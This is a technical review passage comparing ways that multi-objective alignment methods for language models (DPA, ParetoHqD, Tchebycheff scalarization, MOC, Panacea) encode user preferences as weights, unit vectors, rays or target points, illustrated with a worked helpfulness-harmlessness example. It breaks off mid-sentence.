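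Wang and colleagues call the calculation of $R$ linear scalarization, and Mao and colleagues describe the entries of $v$ as the desired weights for helpfulness and verbosity. The model card that Wang published with the trained model includes a system prompt template whose two placeholders for the vector are called "weight_helpfulness" and "weight_verbosity".

Converting one encoding into the other takes a single division. If we multiply a preference vector by a positive number, every response's score changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. A unit vector with no negative entries therefore becomes an ordinary weight vector when we divide it by the sum of its entries, and a weight vector becomes a unit vector when we divide it by its length:

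$$w = \frac{v}{v_1 + v_2}, \qquad v = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}$$

The components of the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) sum to 1.4, so dividing by 1.4 gives weights of about (0.43, 0.57). Every unit vector with nonnegative components can be rescaled this way without changing how it ranks responses, so unit vectors can't select a response that no set of weights would select.

### What negative entries add

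The vector (0.8, −0.6) can't be a weight vector for helpfulness and verbosity, because weights are non-negative. But it matches a weight vector for helpfulness and brevity. Let brevity be 100 minus the verbosity score. Then

$$0.8\,\text{helpfulness} - 0.6\,\text{verbosity} = 1.4\,\big(0.57\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.43\,\text{brevity}\big) - 60$$

with the weights rounded. The factor 1.4 and the constant −60 are the same for every response, so neither affects the ranking. Suppose a long summary scores 80 on helpfulness and 70 on verbosity, and a short one scores 70 and 40. Under (0.8, −0.6) the long summary gets 22 and the short one 32. Under weights of (0.57, 0.43) on helpfulness and brevity, they get about 59 and 66. The short summary wins either way.

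The table converts several directions from DPA's training range into weights. The last column shows how many times larger the score difference between two responses is with the unit vector than with the weights.

| Angle from pure helpfulness | Unit vector (helpfulness, verbosity) | Weights (helpfulness, brevity) | Magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| −15° | (0.97, −0.26) | (0.79, 0.21) | 1.22 |
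| −30° | (0.87, −0.50) | (0.63, 0.37) | 1.37 |
| −37° | (0.80, −0.60) | (0.57, 0.43) | 1.40 |
| −45° | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.41 |

In the main experiment, every direction that Wang and colleagues used in training is equivalent to a set of ordinary weights in which brevity gets at most half the total.

Negative entries are convenient when users disagree about whether a quality is desirable. If one reader wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, a signed entry for verbosity can represent both preferences, whereas non-negative weights need separate scores for verbosity and brevity. The sign also determines what counts as an improvement. Wang and colleagues treat lower verbosity as better when they report that DPA's front dominates the others, but a user who wants detail would draw a different front from the same responses. A negative entry for harmlessness would reward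 harm, and Wang and colleagues drew only non-negative values for it in the three-objective experiment.

Equal steps in angle aren't equal steps in weight. In the table, the first 15° shifts 21 percentage points of weight to brevity, while the last 15° shifts only 13. Sampling angles evenly, as DPA does, therefore gives balanced preferences more training than sampling weights evenly would. Lee and colleagues found that the mix of training weights matters for a model that takes its weights from the prompt, in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training mostly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, it made the front collapse, and training mostly on extreme weights restored it. This is a reason to check how preferences are sampled, but it doesn't favor unit vectors, because a developer can produce either mix with either notation.

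### When the length of the vector matters

In DPA, the vector's length doesn't affect which response is kept. Step 3 only ranks the 16 candidates, and (8, −6) would rank them exactly as (0.8, −0.6) does. The trained model might still respond differently to prompts containing these two vectors, because its training used only unit vectors.

The length of the preference vector $v$ matters in training with a KL penalty. The formula for the optimal policy divides the weighted reward by $\beta$, so doubling $v$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

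Replacing weights with a unit vector can unintentionally change the vector's length. In the running example, with a uniform starting model and $\beta$ at 0.1, equal weights of (0.5, 0.5) produce the partial answer 16% of the time. The unit vector (0.71, 0.71) expresses the same preference but is 1.41 times as long. This has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ to about 0.07, and the partial answer's share falls to 11%. The magnification is largest when all objectives have equal weight and disappears when one objective has all the weight. With ten equally important objectives, it is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Multiplying $\beta$ by the same factor cancels the effect.

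Fixing the sum of the entries doesn't work well once some of them are negative. The entries of (0.8, −0.6) sum to 0.2, and scaling them to sum to 1 gives (4, −3), which is five times as long. The entries of (0.71, −0.71) sum to zero, so no scaling can make them sum to 1. Fixing the length is a sensible convention for signed preferences because it avoids both problems.

### The objections to weights carry over

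DPA maximizes a weighted sum, so objections to linear scalarization also apply to it. Its vector still sets a fixed exchange rate. Under (0.8, −0.6), one point of helpfulness offsets about 1.3 points of verbosity.

Like weights, the vector depends on the units of the reward scores. If we double the verbosity scores, we have to halve the verbosity entry to express the same preference. For example, (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.8, −0.3), or (0.94, −0.35) after we rescale it to length 1, and its angle changes from −37° to −21°. We therefore need to know how the developers scaled the scores to interpret the angle.

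In the running example, no weights can select the partial answer, B, and allowing negative entries does not solve this. With one negative entry, the response that does best on the other objective wins. B comes first only for some vectors with two negative entries, such as (−0.71, −0.71). These vectors reward low scores, so a response that was both useless and harmful, at (0, 0), would beat B.

### Directions in parameter space

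The word "direction" can also refer to a change in a model's parameters. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, trains one such change for helpfulness, $\tau_{\text{help}}$, and another for verbosity, $\tau_{\text{verb}}$, and adds them to the starting parameters $\theta_0$ in adjustable amounts:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda_1 \tau_{\text{help}} + \lambda_2 \tau_{\text{verb}}$$

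The method resembles Rewarded Soups, except that it trains each parameter change using a linear approximation of the network around $\theta_0$, in which the effects of two changes add up. This is meant to make combinations of the changes more predictable.

Erdogan tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, with 6,000 preference pairs per objective. DPA's reward model scored the responses to 100 prompts. Across almost the whole front, the linearized method gave higher helpfulness at similar or lower verbosity than combining ordinary DPO updates did. It also behaved more smoothly when $\lambda_2$ was well above 1, although it didn't reach the lowest verbosity scores.

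The detailed results make these findings less convincing. For ordinary DPO, the helpfulness score at the same setting, (1, 0), is 31.5 in one series and about 51 in two others, a larger difference than most of those between the methods. On held-out pairs, every combination of the two changes, under both methods, favored the response preferred for verbosity less than half the time. In one series, shifting weight from the helpfulness change to the verbosity change raised the helpfulness score from 52 to 57 and made the answers more verbose. Erdogan couldn't compare the method with DPA, whose full training code isn't public, and calls for tests on larger models and more objectives.

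Even a convincing result would not show whether a preference is better expressed as weights or as a desired balance. The vectors $\tau$ describe how to change a model, while a unit-vector preference describes how much a user values each reward. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish giving a model a stated preference from altering its parameters or internal activity. A developer who uses parameter directions still has to choose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each user.

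## How does a line through reward space encode a preference?

A preference ray specifies where the outcome should lie in reward space, whereas weights specify how much each reward counts. Gu and colleagues built ParetoHqD around such rays, releasing it in April 2025 and publishing it at the AAAI conference in 2026. They first object to weights because two responses can earn the same weighted total while representing opposite preferences, as the full answer (A) and the refusal (C) do at equal weights. They argue that a model trained on both learns conflicting patterns.

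### From preference values to a ray

The user of ParetoHqD still supplies ordinary preference values $w$ that are non-negative and sum to 1. The method turns them into a ray in three steps:

1. Run each reward model over the whole dataset and record its highest and lowest scores. The highest scores form the ideal point, $r^{\max}$, and the lowest form the opposite corner, $r^{\min}$.
2. Find a compromise point $W$ that lies, on each objective, a fraction $w_i$ of the way from the lowest score to the highest.
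3. Draw a ray from the ideal point through $W$ and beyond.

In symbols, for each objective $i$,

$$W_i = r_i^{\min} + w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}), \qquad R = r^{\max} + \lambda\,(W - r^{\max}), \quad \lambda \ge 0$$

In the running example both scores go from 0 to 1, so $W$ has the same coordinates as $w$. An equal preference gives $W$ = (0.5, 0.5), and the ray runs diagonally from (1, 1) down through (0, 0). The partial answer (B), at (0.4, 0.4), lies on this ray, while A and C are each 0.71 away from it. The equal preference therefore selects B, which no weight vector can select.

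For a preference of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the ray passes through the points below.

| Point on the ray | Helpfulness ÷ harmlessness | Shortfalls | Ratio of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.65) | 1.3 | (0.15, 0.35) | 3 to 7 |
| (0.70, 0.30) | 2.3 | (0.30, 0.70) | 3 to 7 |
| (0.64, 0.16) | 4.0 | (0.36, 0.84) | 3 to 7 |

In Gu and colleagues' formula, points on one ray have a fixed ratio between their shortfalls from the best reward values, although the text says the reward values themselves have a fixed ratio. A 70/30 preference for helpfulness over harmlessness thus specifies a response that falls 3 points short of the best helpfulness for every 7 points it falls short of the best harmlessness.

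The choice of this ray is partly a convention. Gu and colleagues require only that an objective with a larger preference value have a relatively smaller shortfall, and many rays satisfy that. Their appendix notes that multiplying every preference value by 0.7 before computing $W$ would also work. This would change the ray for every preference except the equal one. For the 70/30 preference, the ratio of shortfalls would be 0.51 to 0.79, or about 1 to 1.5, instead of 1 to 2.3.

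### Why the ray needs a filter

Suppose the model can also give a fourth response, D, which is vague and slightly reckless and scores (0.1, 0.1). B dominates D. But D has equal shortfalls of 0.9, so it lies on the same diagonal ray as B, and its distance from the ray is also zero. The ray specifies a balance between objectives, so distance from it doesn't measure a response's quality.

ParetoHqD handles quality separately, by filtering the data before it uses the ray. It finds all the Pareto optimal responses in the dataset and sets them aside. If there are too few, it finds the responses that are Pareto optimal among the remainder, adds this second layer to the first, and repeats until it has enough. In our example, A, B and C form the first layer and D forms the second, so a developer would train on D only if they needed more than three examples.

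The layers are necessary because high scores are rare. Gu and colleagues use HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 prompts and responses, for their assistant task, and most of its responses have middling scores on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They test 11 preferences with 100 examples each, for a total of 1,100, but set the minimum size of the filtered set at half that, 550, because similar preferences can share examples.

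The filter compares responses across the whole dataset rather than within each prompt, so an answer to an easy question can dominate the best available answer to a dangerous one. Whether a response counts as "high-quality" then depends partly on its prompt, and the filtered data may underrepresent the prompts on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most.

### From the ray to a trained model

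For each preference, ParetoHqD takes the 100 filtered examples nearest to the ray by straight-line distance and fine-tunes a separate copy of Llama-2 7B to reproduce those responses. Gu and colleagues justify the small number with an earlier finding that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to align a model. The proposed explanation is that a model learns almost all its knowledge before alignment, which mostly teaches it which style of answer to use.

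Training runs for 200 steps of 8 examples, so the model sees each of its 100 examples about 16 times. This creates a risk of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its examples instead of learning what they have in common. A second stage is meant to reduce that risk:

1. Take three of the models from the first stage: the two trained for a single objective and the one trained for an equal balance.
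2. Have each of them respond to 10,000 prompts, score the responses, and filter each set in layers as before.
3. For each preference, choose the set that matches its largest preference value, take the 50 responses nearest to the ray, and fine-tune that preference's model on them.

Preferences of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) both use responses from the model trained only for the first objective, even though (0.6, 0.4) is closer to an equal balance than to either extreme. Of the 11 preferences, only (0.5, 0.5) uses the balanced model's responses. This limits data generation to three sets of responses for any number of preferences, but moderately balanced preferences then depend on finding balanced responses in the output of a model trained for only one objective.

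ParetoHqD reported better Pareto fronts than five rival methods, though it differs from most of them in both how it selects data and how it encodes preferences. The ray determines only which examples the model learns from. No step compares the finished model's average rewards with the ray.

### The extremes set the angle

The ray has one clear advantage over raw weights because it adjusts to the units of the reward scores. Doubling every harmlessness score in the running example made a weighted model with equal weights refuse about 98% of the time. With the ray, the same doubling changes the ideal point to (1, 2) and $W$ to (0.5, 1), and B, now at (0.4, 0.8), still lies exactly on the line. With two objectives, rescaling one multiplies every response's distance from the ray by the same factor, so the nearest response stays the nearest. With three or more, rescaling can change the order of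 the distances, because an objective with a larger scale contributes more to them.

The drawback is that the ray depends on the most extreme scores in the data. Gu and colleagues take $r^{\max}$ and $r^{\min}$ from the entire dataset, according to the AAAI version of the paper. Suppose we add one very harmful response, with a harmlessness score of −2, to the running example. The ideal point doesn't move, but $W$ for an equal preference drops from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5), and the ray becomes much steeper. It now passes 0.32 from A and 0.38 from B, so an equal preference selects the full answer instead of the partial one. The added response causes this change even though nobody would choose it and the filter would remove it.

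Rescaling scores to a common range before applying weights has the same weakness. Using, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the extreme scores would make either method less sensitive to a single odd score.

### Tchebycheff scalarization

Another way to ask for balance is to choose the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. This rule is Tchebycheff scalarization, after the mathematician usually spelled Chebyshev. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, adapt it to reinforcement learning and trace it to work on optimization from the 1970s and 1980s. With $r_i^{*}$ as the best attainable score on objective $i$, the rule is

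$$\min_{y}\; \max_i\; w_i\,\big(r_i^{*} - r_i(y)\big)$$

Qiu and colleagues apply the rule to a policy's average rewards and add to each shortfall a very small constant that we can ignore here. For single responses, the table compares the rule with weighted sums and with distance from the ray. The best value in each group is in bold.

| Preference | Response | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Distance from the ray (lower is better) | Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) |
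|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | A (1, 0) | **0.50** | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| | B (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | **0** | **0.30** |
| | C (0, 1) | **0.50** | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| | D (0.1, 0.1) | 0.10 | **0** | 0.45 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | A (1, 0) | **0.70** | 0.39 | **0.30** |
| | B (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | **0.32** | 0.42 |
| | C (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| | D (0.1, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

At equal preference, Tchebycheff scalarization selects B, as the ray does, but it doesn't need a filter to rank B ahead of D. It scores each response by its distance from the ideal point, so a worse response with the same balance gets a worse score.

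The Tchebycheff rule can still fail to separate a response from one that dominates it. A response at (0.4, 0.5) would tie with B at equal preference, because both have a largest shortfall of 0.6 and the rule ignores the smaller shortfall. Qiu and colleagues call options like B in this comparison weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is strictly better on every objective. They prove that when the rule has a single solution, that solution is fully Pareto optimal. They also study a smoothed version that more easily distinguishes Pareto optimal policies from those that are only weakly optimal.

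Qiu and colleagues rewrite the rule in a way that shows how it relates to weights. The largest of several weighted shortfalls equals the highest average that an adversary can produce by choosing how to spread its attention among them:

$$\max_i\; w_i s_i \;=\; \max_{a}\; \sum_i a_i\, w_i s_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

Here $s_i$ is the shortfall on objective $i$. The algorithm alternates between shifting the adversary's $a$ toward the worst-performing objective and updating the policy to reduce the resulting weighted sum. The effective weights $a_i w_i$ therefore change with the results.

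### Where the two rules agree and where they part

Suppose the available options form a continuous front. If the weighted shortfall on helpfulness were the larger of the two, we could reduce the maximum by moving a little along the front toward more helpfulness. The best point is therefore the one where both weighted shortfalls are equal, provided that the front has such a point:

$$w_1 s_1 = w_2 s_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{s_1}{s_2} = \frac{w_2}{w_1}$$

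On ParetoHqD's ray, each shortfall is proportional to $1 - w_i$ when the objectives have equal scales. With two objectives, $1 - w_1 = w_2$ and $1 - w_2 = w_1$, so the ratio of the first shortfall to the second is again $w_2/w_1$. For a preference of (0.7, 0.3), both rules give shortfalls in the ratio 3 to 7.

The table shows that the two methods can still select different responses when none lies on the ray. At (0.7, 0.3), B is nearest to the ray, but Tchebycheff scalarization selects A, whose only shortfall is on the less important objective. The ray and its filter favor B for helpfulness values between about 0.27 and 0.73, while the Tchebycheff rule favors B only between 0.375 and 0.625.

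With three objectives, even the ratios differ. The ray continues to use $1 - w_i$, while the Tchebycheff rule uses $1/w_i$.

| Preference values | Shortfalls on ParetoHqD's ray | Shortfalls under Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1 : 4.5 : 4.5 | 1 : 8 : 8 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1 : 1.4 : 1.6 | 1 : 1.7 : 2.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 : 1 : 2 | 1 : 1 : no limit |

In the last row, the user gives the third objective no importance, yet ParetoHqD's formula produces a ray on which that objective's shortfall is only twice that of the others. A response that did much worse on the third objective and the same on the other two would be farther from the ray, even though this user has no reason to care about that difference.

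The difference grows with the number of objectives. Suppose one objective is twice as important as each of four others, so its preference value is 1/3 and theirs are 1/6. Under the Tchebycheff rule, the shortfall on the important objective is half the shortfall on each of the others, a ratio of 1 to 2. Along the ray, the ratio is only 1 to 1.25. As preference values shrink, $1 - w_i$ approaches 1 for every objective, and ParetoHqD's rays approach equal shortfalls. Gu and colleagues tested at most three objectives, where the effect is moderate. A developer could avoid it by drawing the ray with the $1/w_i$ ratios instead.

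### Older uses of rays in optimization

Rays of the $1/w_i$ kind came into deep learning through multi-task learning, which trains one network on several tasks. Each task has a loss, a measure of error that training reduces. Since no loss can fall below zero, zero loss on every task plays the role of the ideal point, and the losses themselves are the shortfalls. Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, extend a method that they first published in 2020. They call a solution exact for preferences $p$ if it is Pareto optimal and

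$$p_1 l_1 = p_2 l_2 = \dots = p_m l_m$$

where $l_i$ is the loss on task $i$. Such a solution lies where the front meets the ray from zero toward $(1/p_1, \dots, 1/p_m)$. The condition is the one we found for Tchebycheff scalarization, so preferences of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give losses in the ratio of 1 to 8 to 8.

Reaching that point is harder than defining it. An earlier technique, multiple gradient descent, changes the network at each step to lower every loss, and stops when no such change exists. It reaches the front, but at an arbitrary point. Pareto multi-task learning (2019) used reference vectors to divide the front into regions and searched for one solution in each. According to the survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), that approach doesn't guarantee a match with the exact preference, and the number of reference vectors must grow exponentially with the number of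 tasks.

Exact Pareto optimal search tries to move the network closer to both the front and the ray. If it reaches the front away from the ray, it lets some losses rise in a controlled way and moves along the front until it meets the ray. Mahapatra and Rajan prove that under mild assumptions it converges from any random starting point. They note that methods from as early as 1971 searched along a preference direction, but without such a guarantee for the irregular losses of neural networks. Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2024), in *PMGDA*, later proposed a more general version that expresses the user's preference as a constraint function and satisfies it while improving the objectives. They tested it on problems with thousands of variables, including reinforcement learning.

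ParetoHqD borrows the idea of a ray from this tradition but does not use the search. It chooses examples near the ray and relies on fine-tuning to teach the model their balance of rewards.

### Training toward a target point

Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which *One Model for All* introduced in April 2026, brings the preference into the training objective itself. Like MO-ODPO, it trains one model that takes the preference values from its prompt, but it uses reinforcement learning. Training combines two terms:

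$$c_1 \sum_i p_i J_i \;-\; c_2 \max\!\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\bar r, p) - \phi\big), \qquad c_1 + c_2 = 1$$

The first term is a weighted sum, where $J_i$ is the ordinary RLHF objective for reward $i$. The second penalizes the model when its average reward vector $\bar r$ is too far from the preference vector $p$. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the two vectors' components, and $\phi$ is a tolerance, set at 0.1 in the experiments.

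Each term gives a direction in which to change the model, and MOC chooses the $c_1$ and $c_2$ that produce the shortest mixture of the two directions, instead of fixing these weights in advance. A 2009 result shows that this mixture either improves both terms or is zero, in which case no small change improves both. Computing the directions in full would take a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters, so MOC minimizes an upper bound calculated from the rewards. This allowed *One Model for All* to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

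MOC uses the preference vector as a target point, whereas ParetoHqD uses it as the direction of a ray. If scores run from 0 to 1, the target point $p$ is the same as ParetoHqD's compromise point $W$. In the running example with equal preference, the squared error from the target is 0.01 for B and 0.25 for A and C. It is 0.16 for D, and an excellent response at (0.9, 0.9) would have the same error. The second term penalizes a response for being much better than the target just as it does for being much worse, so only the weighted sum distinguishes the two in MOC.

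MOC strengthens this dependence by rescaling rewards. It subtracts the running average from each score, divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1, so an average response scores 1 on every objective. Preference values never exceed 1, so the target is never above average on any objective, and for (0.5, 0.5) it is a full standard deviation below average on both. The second term can teach the model which objective to favor, but a response that matched the target exactly would be mediocre.

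MOC's target and the Tchebycheff rule, as Qiu and colleagues use it, both apply to average rewards, so a policy can count as balanced even if its individual responses are not. At equal preference, a policy that produces A and C equally often meets MOC's target exactly, and its largest shortfall is smaller than B's. ParetoHqD selects individual responses near the ray, so it would train on B.

### What MOC achieved

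*One Model for All* first illustrates the method with a simulated fisherman who chooses at each of 200 steps whether to fish or gather wood. Either choice succeeds half the time, so the front is a straight line on which wood and fish add up to 100. MOC uses the preference as a target ratio. Given a preference of 0.7 for wood, it should collect about 70 wood and 30 fish, and its results were close to such targets. A model trained on the weighted sum uses the same numbers as the value of each resource, and it mostly pursued one resource. That was the right behavior for its objective, because if wood is worth 0.7 and fish 0.3, gathering wood is the better choice at every step, though *One Model for All* presents it as a failure to follow the preference.

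This illustration uses a third kind of ray, which starts at zero reward and keeps the ratio of the rewards constant. On a straight front, it meets ParetoHqD's ray at the same point. On a quarter-circle front with a preference of (0.7, 0.3), a ray from zero reaches rewards of (0.92, 0.39), while a ray from the ideal point reaches (0.82, 0.58). A 70/30 preference therefore has no definite meaning until the developer specifies where the ray starts.

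The main experiments in *One Model for All* used Llama-2 7B and prompts from HH-RLHF to compare MOC with MORLHF, Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context (RiC), a method that puts desired reward scores in the prompt. To measure control, the paper ranked each method's results by their balance between the two rewards and compared this order with the order of the requested preferences using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the orders match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

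| Method | Preferences tested | Kendall's tau, humor and helpfulness | Kendall's tau, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humor and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| RiC | 11 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| MORLHF | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.1 | 8.9 |

*One Model for All* concludes that MOC controls the trade-off better than all baselines, but MORLHF, which uses plain weights, matched its perfect Kendall's tau. MORLHF had only 5 results to order, which is easier than ordering 11, though having fewer results also put it at a disadvantage on hypervolume. Kendall's tau also doesn't measure whether a model reached its target. A model that became only slightly more humorous as the requested humor rose from 0 to 1 could still score 1.00. MOC's lead in hypervolume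 is large for humor and modest for harmlessness.

Control was weaker with harmlessness, helpfulness and humor together. Under MOC, Kendall's tau between the requested value and the reward was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humor. RiC averaged 0.33 on the same test, half of MOC's average.

The most informative experiment removed one term at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B as the base model.

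| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 10.9 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.3 | 0.56 |
| Target matching only | 1.9 | 0.02 |

Target matching alone produced poor responses, as expected from the rescaling, and almost no control. Adding it to the weighted sum improved both quality and control considerably. This is good evidence that the target helps a single model serve many preferences. It is weaker evidence against weights in general, because MORLHF followed the order of preferences perfectly when it trained a separate model for each set of weights.

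The sample responses also show that a balanced score doesn't guarantee a balanced answer. The MOC model was asked how to get close to a crocodile without being snapped at. With all preference on helpfulness, it suggested approaching slowly or distracting the animal with food. With all preference on humor, it recommended a really big hat. With equal preference, it suggested enchantments and leather armor, which is neither very useful nor very funny.

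## Can weights reach every trade-off worth wanting?

If a model has to choose one response from a fixed set, no weights can select the Pareto optimal trade-offs that lie in concave regions of the front. This is the main argument against weights, but it fails if the model can randomize among responses and only its average rewards matter.

### Why no weights select the partial answer

In the running example, the full answer (A) has rewards of (1, 0), the partial answer (B) has (0.4, 0.4) and the refusal (C) has (0, 1). With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, their scores are

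$$A: \; w \qquad\quad B: \; 0.4w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 \qquad\quad C: \; 1-w$$

Since $w$ and $1-w$ sum to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The better of A and C therefore scores at least 0.5 under every weighting, while B always scores 0.4. So no weighting ranks B first, even though B is Pareto optimal among the three responses.

B loses because it lies behind the straight line from A to C, not because it is balanced. A balanced response at (0.6, 0.6) would win for any helpfulness weight between 0.4 and 0.6, while an unbalanced response at (0.3, 0.6) would never win, because it also lies behind the line. As a line of equal weighted score slides toward the ideal point, it always passes the options inside a dent before it reaches the last of their neighbors, so at least one neighbor always scores higher.

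Das and Dennis gave the classical statement of this problem in a 1997 paper in *Structural Optimization* on the drawbacks of weighted sums for generating Pareto sets. The limitation is serious in structural design because an engineer building one bridge can't build half of one design and half of another.

### What randomization changes

A language model usually samples its responses, so the same question can get different answers. A policy that returns A half the time and C half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats B on both objectives. If such policies are available and we judge policies by their averages, B is no longer Pareto optimal, so it doesn't matter that no choice of weights selects it.

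This works for any set of responses. A policy's average reward vector is

$$R(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

Suppose we have two policies, $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$, and follow the first with probability $\alpha$ and the second otherwise. The combined policy gives each response the probability $\alpha\,\pi_a(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_b(y)$, so its average is

$$R(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \alpha\, R(\pi_a) + (1-\alpha)\, R(\pi_b)$$

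As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, this average moves along the straight line between the two original averages. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the line between any two of its points, so it is convex. In the running example, the set is a triangle with corners at A, B and C. Its front is the edge from A to C, and B lies on the side of that edge away from the ideal point.

At any point on the edge of a convex set, we can draw a straight line that touches the set there and leaves the rest of it on one side. The tilt of that line gives weights under which no other point scores higher. If the point is Pareto optimal, we can choose the line so that neither weight is negative. Every Pareto optimal average is therefore a best choice under some weights, although many policies can tie under the same weights, as all mixtures of A and C do at equal weights.

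### The theorems and their assumptions

Reinforcement learning also deals with tasks that require a long series of decisions. For these tasks, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the set of achievable averages is convex under standard assumptions. Researchers in the field had believed for more than a decade that the set could be non-convex, which was the main reason to think that weights would miss Pareto optimal policies. Lu, Herman and Yu model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward vector and moves to a new state.

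The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are bounded, and that later rewards count for less. The policies pick actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Under these conditions, every Pareto optimal policy is also optimal for some set of non-negative weights.

The result is difficult to prove because the agent sees only the current state. If an agent could flip a coin once and then follow one of two policies to the end, its expected rewards would obviously be the average of theirs, but an agent that sees only the current state can't remember how the coin landed.

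A language model doesn't have this problem, because its state is the whole text so far. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a method for mixing two policies that can see the full history. At each step, the mixture combines their probabilities for the next action, weighting each policy by how likely it was to have produced the history. For an equal mixture of A and C, the first few words determine which policy the mixture follows. If the text begins with an apology that only the refusing policy would write, the mixture continues with the refusal.

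Grand-Clément also shows that if an action can have different effects under different objectives, policies that see only the current state may no longer reach the whole front, and finding the best policy for given weights can become computationally intractable. This problem doesn't arise when a model writes a single response, because adding a word produces the same text whether we score it for helpfulness or harmlessness.

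Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, describe the shape more precisely. If the task can start in any state, the achievable averages form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The triangle in the running example is a polytope with one corner for each policy that always gives the same response. Their algorithm uses this structure to find the front without trying many weights. It solves one weighted problem to find a corner, then moves along the edges to neighboring corners. It has to visit every corner of the front, which is practical for small problems but not for a language model, which can write an enormous number of responses.

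Qiu and colleagues prove exactly which set of policies one finds by trying all weights on tasks of fixed length. The set depends on whether policies may randomize and whether any weight may be zero.

| Policies allowed | All weights positive | Zero weights allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | All Pareto optimal policies and no others | All weakly Pareto optimal policies and no others |
| Deterministic | Only Pareto optimal policies, but possibly not all | Only weakly Pareto optimal policies, but possibly not all |

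If some weights are zero, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum may be only weakly Pareto optimal, because an objective with no weight can't break a tie. With all the weight on helpfulness, for example, two equally helpful answers tie even if one is more harmful.

The bottom row contains the classical objection. Qiu and colleagues prove that Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall, can find every Pareto optimal policy in both rows. This helps when the policy must be deterministic, but their training algorithms work only for stochastic policies. They leave an efficient algorithm for the deterministic case as an open question.

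Lu and colleagues give two reasons why weight-based algorithms have still found few trade-offs in practice. Most reinforcement learning algorithms tend to produce deterministic policies, which yield only the corners of the shape. Even when an algorithm can randomize, only very specific weights allow a mixture, and a tiny change in those weights sends the algorithm back to a corner.

They add a bonus for randomness to the reward. This rounds off the flat sides, so each set of positive weights has exactly one best average, and a small change in the weights moves it only a little. On four simulated robots, their algorithm consistently did better than earlier weight-based methods. A very large bonus made training more stable but lowered the final performance, because it noticeably changed the agent's goal.

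RLHF already includes something similar. With a uniform starting model, the KL penalty is equivalent to a bonus for randomness. In the running example with $\beta$ at 0.1, equal weights give one average, (0.48, 0.48), instead of a tie among all mixtures of A and C. Weights of (0.51, 0.49) give (0.53, 0.44), whereas without the penalty they would give the full answer every time.

### Panacea: a theorem for language models

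*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies the convexity argument to language models. It trains one model that can serve any preference, and it uses the preference values to adjust the model's parameters directly instead of putting them in the prompt.

Panacea builds on low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters $W_0$ unchanged and adds a small correction. The correction is a sum of simple patterns of change, each with its own strength. Panacea reserves one pattern for each objective and ties its strength to the user's preference value $\lambda_i$:

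$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} + s \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, u_{k+i}\, v_{k+i}^{\top}$$

The first sum contains $k$ general patterns, which are the same for every user, and the second contains one pattern for each of the $m$ objectives. Training adjusts the patterns $u$ and $v$, the general strengths $\sigma$ and a scale $s$. Zhong and colleagues use eight general patterns in all their experiments.

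The scale matters because the general strengths were typically between 0.01 and 0.00001, far below most preference values. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the scale instead of learning it separately for each part of the network, the fronts were much worse at every value they tried.

For each training batch, the method draws a random preference, inserts it into the formula and trains the model on either the weighted sum or the Tchebycheff objective. A user can later change the preference by changing $m$ numbers. When asked about ways to steal a car, the model refused if harmlessness had all the weight and listed methods if helpfulness did.

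Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front with either training objective, under two assumptions:

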